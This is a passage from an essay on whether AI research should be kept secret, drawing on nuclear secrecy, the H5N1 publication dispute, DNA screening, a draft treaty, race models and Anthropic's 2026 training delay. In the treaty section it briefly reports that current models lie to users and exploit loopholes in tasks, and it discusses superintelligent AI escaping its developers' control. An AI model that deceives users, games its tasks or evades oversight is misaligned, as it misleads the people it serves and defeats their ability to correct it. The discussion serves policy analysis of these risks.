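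That case didn't involve nuclear secrets, so it is evidence about official secrecy in general. It is relevant to AI because tests of a model's dangerous abilities could easily be classified along with the methods that produced them. A government could reduce the danger by giving independent inspectors clearances. But the inspectors still couldn't fully explain to the public why something must stay secret without revealing it, a difficulty Wellerstein describes.

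### What a poor comparison can still teach

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) replies to critics, including Klyman and Piliero, who say the two fields are too different to compare. She accepts most of the differences they list, but argues that people can learn from a comparison without copying a policy from one field to the other, and that they sometimes learn most from the places where the comparison fails.

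Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She added others from their reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, policy or theory. She left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, works that made no recommendations for AI, and arguments for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI. That left 43 works, which she sorted into four problem areas:

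| Problem area | What researchers take from the nuclear case |
|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | How scientists and governments tried to control fission before and just after the first bombs |
| International security | Ideas about deterrence and arms races, and about limiting access to key materials |
| International institutions and agreements | Models such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and methods of checking that states obey treaties |
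| Domestic safety regulation | Rules on risk, liability and accident reporting from nuclear power |

Across these areas, Hatz finds three uses of the comparison that don't require AI to be much like a bomb. It supplies concepts, such as the theory of deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted to predict sabotage between AI rivals. It is also a source of warnings, such as the conclusion in many of the works that an exact copy of the IAEA would fail because software is harder to inspect than uranium. Lastly, it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but governments seriously considered it, which makes a similar proposal for AI sound less absurd.

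Her selection rules meant that the review mostly collected researchers who already found the comparison useful, since someone who thinks it is worthless is unlikely to study a nuclear case in depth and draw recommendations from it. The review therefore shows what these researchers use the comparison for, but not whether their lessons are correct.

Hatz's defence also does little to support guarding AI research like weapons secrets. She agrees that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and a clearance system modelled on the nuclear one would be a direct transfer. The works in her review that deal with secrecy are mostly wary of it. Grace judged Szilard's efforts a limited or ambiguous success. Zaidi and Dafoe concluded from the failure of international control after the war that secrecy can badly damage deliberation within organisations and the trust that cooperation needs.

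Ord's conclusion is the most awkward for Aschenbrenner. He argues that even with security as good as Los Alamos had, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, so developers shouldn't leave safety research to the end in the hope that a long lead will give them time for it. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view could answer that AI companies need much better security than Los Alamos had. They would then have to show that a commercial industry can keep secrets better than a wartime army laboratory did.

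## The case for controlling only the most dangerous parts, as biology does

People who reject the weapons comparison still have to decide how to handle the few AI findings that could help someone kill large numbers of people. Some take biology as a model, where scientists publish nearly everything and review a small class of exceptions. Doing the same in AI would burden researchers far less than a clearance system, if reviewers can identify the dangerous findings.

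### Openness with exceptions

Biological research is open by default. Under a 1985 US directive, the products of basic research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and Lewis and colleagues note that Germany's constitution protects freedom of research. The exceptions are called dual-use research of concern. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, uses the term in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) for work that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, farming or the environment.

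For years US officials used two lists to identify such work, one of dangerous pathogens and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a vaccine ineffective. A project needed special review only if it matched both lists. Scientists could quickly tell whether the rule applied, but Lewis and colleagues point out that it could miss plenty of hazardous work. The mousepox experiment, for example, defeated a vaccine, but a mouse virus is unlikely to appear on a list of agents that threaten people and farms.

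One suggestion is to ask how much a finding adds to what is already public, and whether it could make up for something attackers lack, such as skill or money. Whether to withhold a finding also depends on who the attackers are. A few highly capable adversaries probably know an easily discovered fact already, so publishing it does little harm. If the worry is many unskilled people, even an easy discovery may be worth withholding, because many of them would never make it themselves. Biology's approach therefore suits the threat from terrorists and reckless individuals better than the threat from a rival state.

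Scientists can also restrict a finding to people who have a good reason to see it. The team that withheld the botulinum sequence in 2013 shared it with colleagues so that they could develop an antitoxin, according to *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review for AI companies by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues. But the restriction limited how many groups could check the claim that existing antitoxins did not work. When other laboratories received the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin did work.

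### The H5N1 papers

In autumn 2011 two teams with US government funding submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a model for human flu. Fouchier sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Until these experiments, nobody knew whether it could adapt to spread between mammals.

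The two viruses were quite different, as CIDRAP News reported in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Kawaoka's was a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus, and it killed none of the ferrets. Fouchier had altered H5N1 itself, and his virus could kill ferrets, at least when researchers put high doses directly into their windpipes. The teams had independently found some of the same mutations, which Fouchier said was a shock to both him and Kawaoka.

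In December 2011 the NSABB unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details needed to repeat the work. It wanted health officials to know that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, without telling anyone how to make that happen. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that authorised researchers would still get the full details. The journals held the papers back, although the board had no legal power to make them do so. Flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year.

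The NSABB reversed its advice in March 2012, after receiving revised manuscripts, unpublished data and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority had concluded that neither virus seemed to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not immediately help an attacker. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also feared that withholding useful information would damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness depends on. There was still no workable system for giving sensitive details only to the people who needed them.

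The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data showed that his virus was airborne and apparently as deadly as the original, so the paper would directly help someone misuse it. They also expected little short-term benefit, because existing surveillance could not spot a highly contagious strain before it spread, and natural viruses might evolve differently.

The US National Institutes of Health accepted the majority's advice in April, but the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science* (CIDRAP News, *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, 2012). The Dutch government soon granted him a licence. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods included.

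People who had favoured publication saw the outcome as a sensible correction, because the mutations were useful for surveillance. Opponents concluded that the scientists should never have done the experiments. Lewis and colleagues think the argument remains largely unresolved, and Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who served on the board, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research. The reversal is some evidence against quick decisions by outside reviewers. The board's first vote was unanimous, but after learning more about what the viruses did, two-thirds of its voting members favoured publishing even the more worrying paper.

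### Review before the work starts

One objection is that this kind of review comes too late. When the NSABB saw the papers, the viruses already existed and Fouchier had announced his at a conference. The board could only try to limit how far the details spread, and even that depended on goodwill. Wasil and colleagues report that some scientists have said they would have published a paper against the board's advice. Scientists' careers also depend on publishing, since universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished work.

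Funders can act earlier because they decide whether an experiment happens. In March 2012, a day before the NSABB announced its reversal, the US government introduced a policy that required its agencies to review research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins. The board wanted scientists to identify risks early in a project. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, went further by proposing trials of early-stage peer review, in which other scientists assess an experiment before anyone performs it.

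The rules have changed several times since. A broader policy from 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In July 2026 the government issued its replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

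The new policy replaces the list of agents with a judgment of risk by reviewers. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research on any biological agent meets this definition if it has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. Before applying for funding, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project could meet the definition. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. A single independent body then reviews any such project that an agency is considering, normally within 90 days. Scientists who unexpectedly get a dangerous result must stop and report it within 24 hours. A person or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy only suggests that journals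 consider reviewing such papers more strictly.

Early review works best when the danger is visible in the proposal. The flu teams were investigating whether H5N1 could spread between mammals, so a funder could have seen the risk. The mousepox team only wanted to control mice. Some of the team's colleagues said the result was predictable, but Lewis and colleagues accept that in many cases nobody could have foreseen the hazard. The duty to stop and report is meant for such surprises, but it relies on scientists to recognise and admit them. To check honesty, the review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered.

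The policy has little power over laboratories that take no federal money. The US government encourages them to follow similar procedures, but says it would need new legislation to stop all such research. Critics think the policy is already too restrictive. In *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026), infectious disease experts say that limiting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

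### Screening DNA orders

Biology also has a check that can still work after dangerous information is public. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and find out who the customer is. They began this screening voluntarily, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how it became government policy, with parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

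On 5 November 2026 the White House issued new DNA screening rules, which take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes them in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also require benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised.

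Private buyers are exempt, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require sellers generally to screen, with exemptions for clearly harmless products, according to Fortune (2026).

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among 69 people who signed an open letter in June asking Congress for mandatory screening of DNA orders. They warned of a real possibility that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from getting biological weapons (quoted in Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). Screening would matter more if that happened, because an attacker with perfect instructions may still need to order DNA.

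### Review, staged release and vetted access for AI

AI developers could copy most of these practices. Wasil and colleagues recommend that companies set up review boards of safety and security staff, who would answer a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before anyone published a finding or shared a model. Companies could also store findings in time-stamped private archives so that researchers could prove they were first. Some academic institutions already had milder forms of review in 2023. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had an ethics board for submitted papers, and a Stanford AI institute required ethics approval before the projects it funded could start.

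A company can also release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2, then released larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. However, outsiders replicated the model in the meantime.

Controlled access is easier for an AI model than it was for the flu papers. In 2012 officials would have had to send the methods to selected scientists, who could then have passed them on. An AI company that sells access to a model keeps the weights, so it could answer a vaccine laboratory's questions while refusing the same questions from other people. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI companies could screen customers and their intended uses much as DNA sellers do. Such controls don't work for open-weight models or for training methods.

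Vetted access could also cover the specialised AI tools that biologists use and the data behind them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological AI tools and biological data. That separation is useful because restricting a chatbot's answers doesn't stop a university from publishing a dataset that others could use to train a dangerous tool. Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data, which leaves less to restrict later.

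The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if someone uses software to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The restrictions begin when a scientist proposes to make the agent. Meanwhile, a group of officials will monitor the combination of AI and biology. The exemption is reasonable if laboratory work is the main obstacle to making a dangerous agent, but a design published before any experiment could itself be dangerous data.

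The reply that funders can act early is weaker for AI. Companies pay for most of the research on frontier models, so a government usually has no grant to refuse. It would have to pass a law, attach conditions to its contracts, or trust companies to review projects they hope to profit from. Reviewers also learn less from a proposal. A flu experiment has a stated aim, but training a general model improves many abilities at once, and the developer has to test the model to find out which. Much of the review therefore has to happen after the model exists, as it did with the flu viruses, though a company can still keep the weights on its own servers.

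Biology's approach would also leave most training methods open, because a cheaper way to train any model doesn't specifically help anyone build a weapon. Aschenbrenner would regard leaving them open as giving away the most valuable secrets. Lewis and colleagues' reasoning about capable adversaries implies that publishing such a method does little harm if China would soon discover it anyway, and much more if not.

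## The case for withholding AI research from every developer

Governments that keep weapons secrets assume the knowledge is safe in their own hands and dangerous in an enemy's. Accidents aside, an American nuclear bomb does nothing until an American president orders its use. People who would withhold AI research from every developer expect a sufficiently powerful AI to be different, because nobody yet knows how to make sure it pursues the goals its developers intended. If it escaped their control, it would threaten everyone, whichever country or company had built it.

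This is what Bostrom calls a development hazard, so it matters little who the developer is. An ally who learned the training methods would add to the danger just as a rival would, and so would the company that discovered them.

More developers also mean more chances that one of them is reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. Even careful developers would disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious might decide for everyone. If nine of ten developers judge a system too risky to build, the tenth may disagree and build it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

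*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on Soviet spying, reports that Bostrom and two co-authors proposed in 2016 that anyone in this position should defer to the group. For a dangerous finding, that amounts to keeping it secret by default. But the discoverer still has the finding, and may be the tenth developer. Some people therefore want to stop the research as well as its publication.

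### A draft treaty on research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would withhold AI research from every developer. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and they think companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone can control it. Nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Companies have tried and failed to stop their current models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. If they failed to control a superintelligence, people might not survive to learn from the mistake. Scher and his colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and would halt progress until researchers solve the control problem, which could take decades.

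Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit. The treaty would also restrict research, which they admit is "normally a bad idea". They argue that limits on training would fail without restrictions on research, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed. If methods improve threefold each year, as both they and Aschenbrenner assume, then after four years a run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have taken about 80 times as many operations when the treaty began. Eventually people could train dangerous models on home computers.

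AI can also improve suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress, and inspectors might get no warning of a similar invention. Someone might also develop a quite different approach to AI that needs far less computing power.

The restrictions would cover better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of training them outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing it. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal unless it made AI more capable in general. In the United States, a ban on teaching and publishing would raise a free speech question that the Supreme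 Court has never settled, even for nuclear secrets, because the government dropped the *Progressive* case.

Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the forerunner of the 1954 law, as a precedent for a born-secret rule. But that law reserved nuclear knowledge for government laboratories, which used it to build thousands of bombs, whereas the treaty is supposed to prevent everyone, including governments, from using the research it forbids.

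Withholding AI research from every developer may not fully succeed. Scientists who accidentally discovered a forbidden method would report it through a secure national channel to an international body, which would have to pass every report to the American and Chinese governments. The two governments best able to use the discovery would therefore be among the first to learn of it. The drafters could let the body withhold technical details, but then both governments would have to trust its judgement.

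### Britain's exclusion and the Baruch Plan

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but the United States stopped sharing weapons information with Britain under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Britain built a bomb anyway and tested it in 1952. The United States kept its own bombs and went on improving them, so this was not an attempt to withhold the knowledge from everyone. Still, it suggests that a capable country won't give up a technology just because its allies stop sharing it.

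Also in 1946, American officials proposed restrictions that would have applied to their own country. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan that followed it would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work and the raw materials for bombs.

Researchers whose work Hatz reviews give several reasons for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing hostility between the superpowers, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. It had reason to, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before building one. The plan also denied the Soviet Union a veto over punishments for cheating. *Nuclear Espionage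 and AI Governance* suggests that the 1946 exposure of Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, also made governments less likely to hand over control.

The draft AI treaty avoids some of these problems. China would sit on the governing council as America's equal from the start and would run its own checks, and Scher and his co-authors accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. But companies could keep running their existing models, and the best of these are American, so China might see a freeze as another attempt to lock in an advantage.

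Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Even that treaty let five countries keep their weapons. An AI treaty may likewise be impossible until both governments fear the technology itself, and Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that neither was worried enough in 2025.

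The leader could make a deal more attractive by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Under some conditions, both sides would keep such a pact out of self-interest. For AI, the leader might share medical tools or safety methods.

### Why rivals cut corners

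Without an agreement, developers may race even if they all understand the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

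A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the next by an amount Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). These two values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. Between bitter rivals (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6 and therefore a 40 per cent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.3 raises that chance to 70 per cent.

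Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because it lets teams work out when cutting corners would help them win. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, all choose the same moderate level of caution. A team that learns it is weak drops its precautions to have any chance of winning. If teams also know their rivals' capabilities, a leader with a rival close behind has to take more risks. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when *μ* is 1.5, meaning the largest possible capability gap is 1.5 times what a team gains by dropping all precautions.

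| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

When rivals are less hostile to each other, it is slightly safer for each to see everyone's capability than to see only its own. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, which supports keeping the knowledge from newcomers, including allies.

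The model supports hiding a project's progress rather than its methods. AI companies mostly do the reverse, advertising what their models can do and withholding their methods. However, a reader who commented on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* pointed out that a team that can't see its rivals' progress doesn't know when it is ahead, so it may assume the worst and do as little safety work as possible. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements depend on. Their model also gives teams no option to stop, so it can't show whether a ban would hold.

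### When the team behind takes the gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. In their model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), two states learn about a technology over time, and each can deploy it now or wait until it understands the risks better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is too weak to win even by cutting corners, a clear lead is safer, as in the earlier model. But a very hostile state that is not far behind may deploy an unsafe version because it has no other way to win. In that case, a disaster would be less likely if that state caught up. In both models, more enmity never makes a race safer.

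Some experimental evidence supports the worry about the team that is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they could choose safe or unsafe development, and those who were losing chose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. A game is weak evidence about how companies or governments would behave, but the result suggests that competition can make people reckless even if they don't underestimate the risk.

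This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan to protect a lead by keeping methods from China. A Chinese developer a few months behind a closed American project could be the kind of hostile, capable competitor that takes dangerous risks. Sharing the methods would help only if that developer then became more careful, and it would leave two developers able to cause a disaster. People who want to withhold research from everyone would rather have no race.

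Governments may resist because they see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, makes the opponent more likely to race and may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect. A government that accepted this would have a selfish reason to hold back, but one that expected superintelligence to be easy to control would not.

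### Anthropic's training delay

A developer can also delay its own work without waiting for a treaty. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

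Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The median model estimate from his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed a training run but not its research, which probably explains much of the difference between six weeks and a few days.

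Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. The shorter wait would have a larger effect because it slows research again with each new model. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they support the treaty drafters' claim that limits on training are not enough.

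One company can achieve little alone. Scher and his co-authors estimate that even a pause by the whole United States might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wants Anthropic to set an example that others copy, partly by publishing its safety techniques. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead also spurs its competitors to race towards superintelligence. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown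 with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research at the slowest pace that kept America from losing.

### Checking a ban on ideas

Outsiders could not easily check even Anthropic's delay. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on a discussion site in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether the company might have finished pre-training some models and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a trick. A ban on research is harder to check than a pause in training, because a new idea may take only a few people and ordinary computers, while a large training run takes thousands of chips.

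Scher and his co-authors would therefore monitor people as well as chips. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of their jobs, and place auditors in the organisations most likely to break the rules. The International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, is a partial precedent.

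Inspectors could also look for signs that someone had used a forbidden idea. Training runs large enough to need monitoring could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research. Whistleblowers could get asylum, and employers could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them. The council could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only by consensus. The United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories, a kind of veto that Baruch had tried to rule out.

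Scher and his co-authors think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but concede that a few researchers could work on a new approach without being noticed. Millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching researchers will also become less useful as AI models do more of the research. In 2025 the treaty's drafters thought that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, but Amodei now thinks models may soon be able to build their own successors without human help. If he is right, inspectors would have to check what existing models were working on, which the drafters expect to be much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

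Secrecy between competitors makes breaking an agreement more tempting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to slow down but can see each other's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking the agreement. Developers that agreed to withhold research from the world would therefore have to let inspectors, and perhaps one another, see much more of their work than they do now.

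## Whether AI has a physical bottleneck like fissile material or a laboratory

A leaked secret does less harm if the person who gets it still needs something scarce, such as fissile material for a bomb or laboratory skill for a pathogen. Many people hope chips can be the scarce ingredient in AI. If they are, a company could survive the leak of a training method, and governments could monitor hardware instead of ideas.

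### Why published bomb science did not arm most countries

The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on making fissile material. Ord breaks down the cost as follows:

| What the money paid for | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mostly plants for separating uranium) | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 4% |
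| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and air force training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

At its peak in June 1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one in a thousand Americans. The scientists mattered more than the budget suggests, because money could not have produced many more first-rate physicists in time. But a country that learned everything those physicists knew would still have had to pay most of the project's cost.

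The US government published much of that knowledge. The Smyth Report of August 1945 covered uranium separation, reactor building and plutonium production, though it left out implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates. Ord thinks the report would have greatly helped many countries' programmes, but their governments would still have needed plants like those at Oak Ridge or Hanford. No terrorist group has ever used a nuclear weapon, and only nine countries have them today, partly because several others that could have built a bomb chose not to for political reasons.

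The Allies also tried to corner the market in uranium ore, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade supply. The shortage hurt the Soviet Union, which had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943, though a graphite reactor needed about 50. Uranium that the Soviets found in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. But low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control for long, and Soviet spies had learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium, which made the country's small supply more useful.

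The separation plants were a weaker barrier than their cost suggests. A centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas, so that the slightly heavier isotope moves outwards. American, British and Soviet teams gave up on centrifuges during the war. Afterwards, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got them working with fairly minor changes, all based on existing engineering. These centrifuges were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord believes centrifuges could have worked during the war if the American and Soviet teams had not settled on a basic design so early.

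Part of the physical barrier to obtaining fissile material was a lack of knowledge. Governments that rely on the material's scarcity still have good reason to guard centrifuge designs, because a better enrichment method makes the material cheaper.

### How much protection laboratory skill gives

Biology has no ingredient as hard to get as plutonium, so people who worry about bioterrorism often take comfort in how difficult laboratory work is. Besides a written protocol, a novice needs steady hands, sterile habits and some idea of what to do when the cells die for no obvious reason. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate how long these skills take to learn:

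| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring tiny volumes and keeping samples sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures, such as contamination | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to different equipment or organisms | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

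Jia and her co-authors argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have. About 7,500 students, including teenagers, take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer living things. Jia and her co-authors accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier. They work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and draw mainly on their own laboratory experience, so their estimates are informed opinion rather than measurements.

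*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment, a randomised trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants received no protocols or equipment training and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, which together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

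Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure, and they learned to grow cells about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

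Nine people completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. The success rate was low, and an attacker would also have to find a laboratory, but the result shows that the barrier doesn't stop everyone.

Some of the novices failed because they chose the wrong materials rather than because of poor lab technique. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's notebooks and chats in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments and a suitable method, and they could do this entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 tried a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore 41 per cent, not the 21 per cent that the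 original count implied. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41 per cent could be too high for novices in general. The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

AI helps novices much more when all the work is on a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They estimated that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, the raw scores were about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, so most answers were still wrong. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which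 suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the best out of them.

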